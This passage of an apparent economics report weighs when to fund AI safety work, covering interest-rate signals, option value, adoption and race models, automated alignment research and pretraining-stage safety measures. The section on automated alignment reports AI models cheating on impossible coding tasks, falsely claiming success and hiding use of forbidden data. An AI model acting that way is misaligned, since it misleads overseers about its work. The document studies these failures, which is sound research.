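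Jones also considers an AI that finds cures and lowers ordinary death rates, which could justify much larger risks. If AI halved a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying, a person with a pure time preference of 1 percent who cared only about their own life should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 36 percent, whatever the value of θ. In *The Paradox of Doom*, however, ordinary death risk has no effect on the calculation for a family in which births replace deaths. Someone who values the family's survival gains nothing from the lower death rate and should not accept any extra extinction risk for it.

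### What interest rates reveal

If investors expected AI to bring rapid growth or extinction, interest rates should already be high. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders demand a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either AI powerful enough to transform the economy was a long way off or the markets were badly mistaken.

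An extinction hazard of 1 percent a year should add about one percentage point to real interest rates. If investors believed Gan's milder scenario, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, and took catastrophe to mean extinction, they would want annual interest about 19 points higher on loans over that period. Bond yields clearly don't reflect such a risk, but they may be a poor guide to extinction, because investors who bet on it can't collect their winnings afterwards. They gain only if they spend more beforehand or if other investors come to agree with them in time.

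The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the theory suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly created things that nobody can buy today, such as drugs that add decades to life, people might save more to afford them, and interest rates would fall.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields on US government bonds moved around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading AI companies released new models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely.

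Andrews and Farboodi call the two extreme outcomes "doom", which is extinction, and "bliss", which is growth so fast that scarcity ends. Either would make savings worthless, so both have the same effect on prices, and the model can't show which one investors had in mind.

The newer version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases and when they controlled for other economic news.

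So news of faster AI progress seems to lower interest rates, contrary to Chow and his co-authors' theory. In the simple model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to expect less growth because AI was advancing faster. The new models may have made them less worried about extinction, but we can't confirm that from the yields.

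Another explanation is that investors may accept lower yields when they become more optimistic about AI, because they expect faster growth to make US government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that faster growth would raise tax revenue much more than public spending. It estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would increase the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion. Yields may also fall if AI gains go mostly to wealthy households, which save more and buy more safe bonds.

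Other research adds to the uncertainty. Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rise around releases of models that anyone can download and fall around releases of models that the developer keeps private. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that compete for wealth because the richest will control the most AI labour. This competition can raise interest rates substantially before the AI arrives, so even high rates would not be clear evidence of expected growth or extinction.

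Share prices are also hard to interpret. In *Hedging the Singularity*, investors pay extra for AI shares as protection against losing their livelihoods to AI, though the chance of extinction makes the shares worth somewhat less. A high price may therefore reflect either hope of getting rich from AI or fear of losing income to it.

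## Deciding whether to wait for more information

Market prices give little information about how dangerous AI will be, so a planner may prefer to wait until researchers know more. Waiting has an option value because it keeps a choice open. Economists first worked out this value for wild land and later debated how it applies to climate change, where it can favour either delay or action.

### The value of an open choice

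In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of wild land that its owner could preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know how valuable the wild land will be, but will find out before the second period. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the model in its simplest form.

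Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing the land gains 5 in the first period compared with preserving it. In the second period, development is equally likely to gain another 20 or to lose 16. Developing now is worth 5 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 16 = 7 on average. An owner who waits gives up the 5 but develops only if it will gain the 20, which is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 on average. Waiting is better, even though developing now is profitable on average.

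An owner who forgot about the coming news would get this wrong. The second-period gain averages 2, so waiting would seem to be worth 2 and developing now 7. The difference between 10 and 2 is Arrow and Fisher's option value. If a is the second-period value of preserving the land and b the value of developing it,

$$\text{option value} = E[\max(a,b)] - \max(E[a],E[b]),$$

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. Option value is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the news. It is zero if no possible news would change the decision. If the bad outcome were a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 16, the owner would develop the land either way and would have no reason to wait for the news.

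Fisher argues that this is the same quantity as the option value in the modern theory of business investment, which is how much an investor gains from being able to postpone. In the example, however, the gain from being able to postpone is only 3, the difference between 10 and the 7 from developing at once. The two quantities are equal only if an owner who expected no news would also leave the land undeveloped in the first period.

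In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result the same year, using the example of a ring road through the forests around Paris. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The argument requires uncertainty, an irreversible act and, as the OECD points out, an opportunity to learn more.

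### Sunk costs and lasting damage

This is harder to apply to protection against a danger, because both paying and not paying can be irreversible. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) explains how these two irreversibilities favor opposite decisions. A power company that installs equipment to prevent acid rain can't get its money back if acid rain turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But the risk of permanent damage, such as the extinction of a species, is a reason to act.

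Whether to wait depends on which mistake people could not correct later. If the damage would last and protection is easy to cancel, they should worry about learning that the danger is large, because they can relax the rules if it turns out to be small. They should worry about learning that the danger was small when the damage would fade quickly but the money spent on protection can't be recovered.

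Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyzed in theory the conflict between the risk of sinking money into unneeded protection and the risk of allowing too much pollution. Kolstad also added learning to Nordhaus's climate model and found that only the sunk cost of protection mattered, so governments should do less to cut emissions in the near term. Warming builds up so slowly in the model that a government that had allowed too much pollution could always cut emissions a little more later.

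In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that the prospect of better information justified smaller emission cuts now for most of the values they tried, contrary to the common view that it justifies deeper ones. Arrow and Fisher's result holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the one about the land, but it can fail when people choose how much to do. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that the result holds more widely than economists generally recognize, though not if people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another.

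Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calculates how long sunk costs should delay action. In the simplest version, the harm done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, and a government can pay once to end emissions forever. An ordinary cost-benefit test tells the government to pay when the harm reaches a certain level. But the harm might fall again after the money has gone, so the government should wait until it reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that level. If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

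$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}},$$

where r is the discount rate and σ is the typical size of a year's change in the harm. With r at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent, γ is 2, so the harm must reach twice the ordinary level before the government pays. With σ at 40 percent, it must reach 3.7 times that level. Saphores and Carr studied uncertainty about the environment itself and concluded that if it is large enough, people should cut emissions immediately.

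Pindyck's model favours delay because paying commits the government to the whole cost, while waiting another year adds only one more year of pollution. For AI safety, the same comparison may favour paying now, because a funder who stops a research programme after a year has lost only that year's budget, while a year without protection could include an irreversible catastrophe.

Few of the climate models that favour delay include catastrophes. Pindyck reports that adding one leads to earlier and stricter action only if pollution strongly affects how likely the catastrophe is. In a model by Clarke and Reed, people who face a constant hazard they can't influence should pollute more, because the catastrophe will come sooner or later whatever they do. So the possibility of an AI catastrophe justifies early spending only if the spending lowers the risk.

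### A worked example

Suppose that a danger from AI is equally likely to be real or imaginary. Protection costs 40 now, or 60 if people wait until they know whether the danger is real, because they have to do the work in a hurry. If the danger is real and they have no protection, the harm costs 100. These numbers are invented, and they are present values, so they need no further discounting.

Paying now costs 40 whatever the truth is. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary. If it is real, there is a chance q that it strikes before the news arrives and costs 100. Otherwise people pay 60 for protection. The average cost of waiting is

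$$0.5\times[100q + 60(1-q)] = 30+20q.$$

Waiting is cheaper than paying now if q is below 50 percent. If the harm costs 1,000 instead of 100, the average cost of waiting is 30 + 470q, and waiting is cheaper only if q is below about 2 percent.

The table gives the highest q at which waiting is still the cheaper choice, for different views of the danger.

| Chance that the danger is real | Harm of 100 | Harm of 1,000 | Harm of 10,000 |
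|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | any q | 36% | 3.4% |
| 25% | any q | 11% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 70% | never wait | never wait | never wait |

People who think the danger is probably not real can accept a much higher q, since they will probably never have to pay. For someone who thinks the danger is 70 percent likely to be real, waiting is always worse than paying now, because late protection costs 42 on average even if the news is certain to arrive in time.

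The tests could also miss a real danger, which would leave people as unprotected as if it had struck before the results arrived. The limits in the table therefore apply to the combined chance that the results come too late or the tests miss the danger. If the danger has a 50 percent chance of being real and the harm is 1,000, a test that misses 5 percent of real dangers makes waiting the wrong choice, however quickly the results arrive.

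The International AI Safety Report (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for firm evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them unprepared or too late to respond. The review makes no policy recommendations, but it describes two approaches already in use: early warning systems that trigger protective measures when new evidence appears, and requirements that developers show evidence of safety before they release a model.

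In the example, the case for waiting depends at least as much on q and the size of the harm as on the strength of the evidence. Someone who says the evidence for a catastrophic risk is too weak to justify spending should also explain why better evidence is likely to arrive before the catastrophe.

### Gradual adoption

People can also wait to use the technology itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. In a disaster, the damage exceeds the benefit in every sector using the new technology, and some sectors can't switch back.

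Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it is equally likely to arrive in any year, so each quiet year makes people a little more confident that there won't be one. This is learning by waiting, because the news comes at the same speed whether the whole economy uses the technology or nobody does. A sector should adopt the technology once

$$\text{extra output this year} > \mu\times\lambda\times\eta\times\text{loss from being stuck}.$$

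μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly chance of arriving if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which μ, the believed chance of disaster, starts at 20 percent. They chose twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts because they also wanted to cover lesser harms. If there is a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that use the technology are then stuck with it and suffer damage of one to five times their output. The believed chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40.

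The safest sectors adopt the technology first, and the others follow at an increasing pace as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. The model's equations imply that with this faster improvement, the first sectors adopt after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones adopt later.

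Faster growth slows full adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so the harm to a sector that can't switch back increases every year. A few years' delay also loses only a small part of the value of output, because with output growing by 3.8 percent a year and the example's discount rate of 4 percent, nearly all of that value lies in the distant future.

But this result assumes that an extra dollar is worth as much to rich people as to poor ones (θ = 0 in the Ramsey rule). If θ were 1, the discount rate would rise by one point for every point of growth, and permanent damage would no longer count for more when growth is faster. The case for gradual adoption is more robust. It depends mainly on the assumptions that information arrives only with the passage of time and that some sectors can't switch back.

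Private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but couldn't correct the order. A government could instead ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it seemed safe enough.

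### Learning by using the technology

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) noted in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 model of the wild land also assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the owner does. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes learning by doing. In the main model, people can discover a harm only by using AI, and they are more likely to discover it if they use AI more in the first of two periods.

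Suppose that in each period, full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 10 percent less than the first. If people could learn nothing more, they should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below one in three.

Now suppose that the chance is 40 percent and that people can stop using AI after the first period. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in that period but reveals the truth. If AI is harmless, they keep using it, which adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average. The total is 0.34, so they should adopt it immediately even though they expect to lose at first. With these numbers, immediate adoption is worthwhile up to a 49 percent chance of harm. (A sign error in the draft's formula would put the limit at 90 percent.)

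If people can't stop using AI once they have started, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 21 percent. If the chance is one in three, they should adopt it at half scale. This gives them an even chance of detecting the harm if it exists, and limits the damage they can no longer avoid.

Gans compares learning by doing with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone using the technology. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning anything, and a pessimist would not.

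| How people learn | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and some pessimists speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists don't change |

Acemoglu and Lensman's model belongs in the bottom right cell, although only some sectors in the model are unable to stop using the technology. The case for moving quickly is strongest in the top left cell, where people can learn only from use and can stop if they discover a harm.

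That plausibly describes the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Laboratory tests may miss these harms, which depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change how millions of people behave. But the model doesn't support learning about extinction by doing, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. Deployment can help with such a danger only if it first produces smaller warning signs and people understand them in time.

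### A speed limit

In practice, people learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model of an AI firm and a regulator. The firm can increase the scale of its technology but never reduce it. Increasing the scale reveals some information, and time reveals more. Some side effects show up only after the technology has been used at large scale for a long time.

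The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator. The regulator doesn't know how much more, or exactly what the firm wants, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of a technology at each date, depending on the evidence so far. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and makes that path the maximum. For example, the cap might be 2 units this year and 5 next year if no sign of harm appears, but stay at 2 if one does.

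The firm can go slower than the cap. If it does, it probably has private information that makes caution worthwhile even for a firm that likes risk, and caution is then better for society too. If the firm has no extra information and goes as fast as the cap allows, the result is what the regulator would have chosen itself. So the regulator does at least as well, on average, as if it had run the technology alone.

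Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later. This matters because a firm that expected the regulator to back down could plan around it.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the firm is more willing to take risks than society. If the firm were too cautious, a cap would not help, and society would lose useful technology. The model also doesn't determine how fast the cap should change. A regulator would have to measure scale, decide what counts as evidence of harm and choose the cap's path, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate. They think the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is some evidence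 about how dangerous those systems were, but a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was worth taking.

### Slow deployment and early research

In these three models, using the technology is the act that people may be unable to undo. Uncertainty can be a reason both to deploy a technology slowly, because deployment exposes people to its harms, and to pay for safety research early, because research can reveal those harms in advance. The models therefore don't imply that uncertainty is a reason to put off safety research.

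Gans's model can show how the two fit together. In the earlier case, where AI has a 40 percent chance of being harmful and people can stop using it, adopting it immediately was worth 0.34. People could instead wait one period while researchers test it, then adopt it only if the tests find no harm. If the tests detect half of all harmful technologies, waiting is worth only 0.18, because people will often adopt a harmful one anyway. If they detect 90 percent, waiting is worth 0.47. With these numbers, waiting is better than immediate adoption only if the tests detect more than about 72 percent.

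A government that slows AI down but also postpones its testing budget may give up the benefits of the technology and learn very little. Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out this problem because news arrives at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on anyone's research budget. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that slower growth also gives people time to develop protective measures, and their model can include this as a chance that a dangerous technology becomes safe. But that chance depends only on the date and the scale of the technology, even though someone has to pay to develop the protective measures.

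A safety budget can be split in this way. In the worked example, suppose the danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, the harm is 1,000 and q is 10 percent. Waiting costs 77 on average, so people should buy protection now for 40. If a monitoring programme could cut q to 1 percent, waiting would cost only 34.7. That is 5.3 less than buying protection now, so the programme would be worth buying at any price below 5.3. People could then postpone the expensive protection until they knew whether they needed it.

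Some early spending is useful because it gives people something to switch to. Gans suggests funding AI designs that the market neglects, in case the dominant design turns out to be harmful. In nuclear power, for example, military needs shaped the early choice of reactors, and the industry continued along that path instead of developing designs that might have been safer or more efficient. Without an alternative, even clear evidence of harm may come too late to help much.

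### Rivals

Option value also depends on the choice staying open while people wait. For an AI company with a rival, it may not. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe, and the leader wins most of a prize V while the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their payoffs are

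$$\text{leader} = (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,$$

$$\text{follower} = S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

A player who expects the other to deploy will compare these two payoffs. The catastrophe appears in both, so it cancels, and leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, that a catastrophe would cause each player a loss of 1,000, and that the follower gets no share of the prize. Leading is then better than following if the prize is above 12.5, but better than neither player deploying only if the prize is above 262.5. With a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each player rushes to be first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the second threshold to 512.5 and leaves the first at 12.5.

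News about the danger has little value in such a race. As with the landowner, information has value only if it can change a decision, and learning that the catastrophe would be twice as bad would not change any decision here. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster would not slow the race.

The race is worse if each player believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. A player who thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and its rival's 70 percent, has an extra incentive to deploy first, worth 0.1 × D, or 100 in the example. This incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe.

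This gloomy result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player waits. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players first choose whether to race. There, mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first, because neither player gains by breaking it. The size of the danger can therefore matter a lot before a race starts, or if each side can see that the other has stopped. Sharing the prize would also help. In the example, the reckless range of prizes disappears if the follower gets about 49 percent.

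A company that cannot delay deployment can still start its safety work earlier. Rivalry also gives outside funders less time, because developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone has good evidence about it. In the worked example with a harm of 100, if a race raises q from 20 to 60 percent, the average cost of waiting rises from 34 to 42, which makes paying 40 now the cheaper option.

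## Judging whether early safety research keeps its value

The worked example in the last section assumed that protection costs more if people wait (60 instead of 40). Safety research could instead cost less later, since researchers will know more about the danger and may have AI to do much of the work. If late protection cost only 20 and the harm were 1,000, waiting would be cheaper whenever the chance of being too late was below about 6 percent, up from 2 percent in the earlier example. So the case for paying early depends partly on how much of today's research will still be useful when the danger arrives.

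### What to do early and what to leave until later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five ways timing changes the value of such work. Only one, which Ord calls nearsightedness, is a reason to wait. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Nearsightedness favours leaving detailed research on a particular danger until the danger is close.

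The other four are reasons to start early, though for different kinds of work.

| Effect | Example | Work it favours early |
|---|---|---|
| Course setting | A movement trains specialists in one risk when it needs generalists | Research into which problems matter most |
| Self-improvement | A student takes a degree at the start of a career, not near the end | Training, better-run organisations, political influence |
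| Growth | New recruits go on to recruit others | Movement building, fundraising, investment |
| Serial depth | Builders can't start one storey until the storey below is standing | Deep research that has to pass through many stages |

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. An hour of early movement building might lead to a hundred hours of later work. These were rough judgments. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the examples in the business literature covered a couple of years at most.

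The advice depends heavily on the date of the danger. Ord relied on a survey that put human-level AI at around 2040 or 2050, so most of the danger seemed 25 to 35 years away. If a movement grows by 20 percent a year, an hour of recruiting becomes about 95 hours after 25 years. An hour of recruiting in 2026 would become 13 hours by 2040, Erdil's median date, and only 1.7 hours by 2029. Nearsightedness also fades as the danger gets closer. Serial depth becomes more important, because the length of a two-year sequence of experiments hardly mattered in 2014, but such a sequence could now take up all the time that is left.

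Ord's reasoning therefore favours immediate direct research for someone who expects the danger in two or three years, but still gives someone who expects it in 2040 a good reason to recruit. Even in 2014, Ord wanted some detailed research straight away, to find out whether the risk was credible and to give the field enough academic standing to attract more people.

### Letting AI do the research

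The case for postponing safety research is much stronger than it was in 2014, because AI can now do some of the work. Later researchers will also be able to experiment on the dangerous systems themselves, instead of on weaker stand-ins.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight AI research tasks covered topics such as preparing training data and making models resist manipulative prompts. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Human experts attempted the same tasks with the same coding agent and limits.

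Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each task (with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.4 times), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, unlike much safety research.

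Other experiments test AI on safety problems directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

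The agents' best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) and fairly well on code (0.47). But in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a model that Anthropic sells, and it gained only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they adapted the method badly, but also note that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

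In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

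In an early trial on a frontier model, agents trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The trained model did almost as well on the same ten faults as the version Anthropic released. This is better evidence for deferral than the failed trial of the weak-to-strong method, though it covers only those ten faults.

Cheap AI labour raises k, the safety productivity of a later dollar, but the work that people still have to do limits the gain. If AI does half the work on a problem at one-thirtieth of the cost and people do the rest, a dollar buys 1.9 times as much research. If AI does 90 percent of the work, a dollar buys 7.7 times as much. In the earlier comparison of giving now and giving later, a donor who expected others to be giving $40 billion a year needed a threefold gain to justify waiting, which would require AI to do about 69 percent of the work.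 The 70-fold gain needed if others give $1 trillion a year would be impossible at this cost ratio, because a dollar would buy only 30 times as much research even if AI did everything.

So far, AI is weakest at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. Because the test had only 92 pairs, the model's true figure could be about ten points higher or lower. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper and proposed small experiments. Most were sound, but few opened a new direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also finds that people are still pivotal to coming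 up with ideas.

Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for poor judgment by trying a great many ideas cheaply. This could work well where a reliable score shows which ideas succeeded, but safety research often lacks one.

### What has to exist before AI takes over

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this lack of reliable scores could be disastrous, because AI-generated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research are not secretly working against their developers. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how it behaves in tests or how well a technique works on weaker models. People often misjudge how much such evidence proves. Training AI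 to produce research that people approve of makes this worse, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are harder to catch.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three tests has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But they might share a flaw that makes them all useless, perhaps because copies of the same AI designed them. If there is a 2 percent chance of such a flaw, all three will miss the system about 20 times as often. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the flaw, but here a developer might release the system first.

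Some current models already produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden data. They could check each run against clear rules, but it is much harder to check a judgment about whether a whole body of research shows that an AI is safe.

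Many plans for automated safety research have each generation of AI help show that the next is safe. People must therefore be able to trust the first generation without its help, and they need a way to check its answers to questions that have no clear test. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training AI on problems people can check, in the hope that good performance carries over to harder ones, and splitting hard questions into parts people can check. Neither approach is ready, and a developer who postpones this research until AI can do it will have no good way to judge the results.

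Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They think agents might find a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, which would let AI work on problems without a clear score. That is possible, but someone would still have to confirm that the solution worked on those problems, so it doesn't remove the need for earlier research on how to check results.

They also suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. This applies only to work that can be divided up. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra chips allow more experiments in each round, while extra time allows more rounds of learning from the results. Suppose a problem needs ten rounds and each takes a human team three months, for a total of 30 months. If AI could match the 2.3-fold efficiency of Opus 5.5 on this problem, the work would take about 13 months, which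 is still too long for a funder who starts six months before the danger.

Long rounds of experiments are a particular problem for research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists expense and slow feedback among the difficulties of experiments on pretraining data.

Experienced people are also hard to get at short notice. The 28 researchers in Chen and colleagues' study averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. To get 28 more people with that much experience by mid-2029, a funder would need newcomers to start now or would need to hire from other safety projects. Experienced researchers' judgment is valuable because even they find the questions hard. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68 percent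 after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues set aside the less confident answers.

### Early and late measures in a training run

After pretraining, developers teach a model to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests, a stage called post-training. Anyone with a copy of the model can then train it a little further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can undo safety measures, even if the new data is harmless. Several teams have therefore tested whether safety measures last longer if developers introduce them during pretraining.

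O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They then tried to train the missing knowledge into the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, and the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train them originally. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

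In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary safety post-training, fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests. A model with ordinary pretraining complied 38.8 percent of the time. Removing all unsafe text from pretraining raised the rate to 43.8 percent. Rewriting the unsafe text to explain its dangers, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons, lowered the rate to 20 percent. Also tagging harmful passages, so that the model could avoid producing similar text, lowered it to 8.4 percent.

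Removing text worked in one study and backfired in the other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while willingness to help with harmful requests does not. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly argues that a model can learn unsafe behaviour from completely safe text.

The models in *Safety Pretraining* all looked about equally safe until they were fine-tuned on mathematics. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same delay in an experiment with music data, where early exposure showed a benefit only after further training. A developer who tests a model just after post-training could therefore conclude that safety measures in pretraining were a waste of money.

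In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text that included about 1 percent invented documents about AI systems behaving well. They then gave the model scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Before post-training, the documents cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. The team also tried adding the documents only at the very end of pretraining. The table compares early and late measures in the three studies.

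| Study | Early measure | Late measure |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering before pretraining: resists up to 10,000 steps of tampering | Safeguards after pretraining: resist less than a tenth as much |
| Maini and colleagues | Harm tags in pretraining: about 8% of harmful requests succeed | Harm tags only in post-training: about 30% |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents throughout pretraining: 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training | Documents in the last 1% of pretraining: 15.2% |

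In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the late measure did almost as well with about a tenth as many documents. They couldn't repeat the runs because pretraining is expensive, so the two-point difference may be due to chance.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of safety data as Maini and colleagues but varied whether it was introduced at the beginning, after 20 percent or after 60 percent of pretraining. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, starting at 20 or 60 percent usually gave the safest results. Starting at the beginning was best when the models used the harm tags to steer away from dangerous text. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of timing.

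Later studies also don't show that starting as early as possible is best. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), safety text made a model's refusals more durable only if it came last in pretraining, and the model then also refused more harmless requests. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), models that received safety training between pretraining and fine-tuning stayed safe even when the fine-tuning included less safety data. Together, the experiments give good reason to introduce some safety measures before post-training, but little reason to introduce all of them at the very start.

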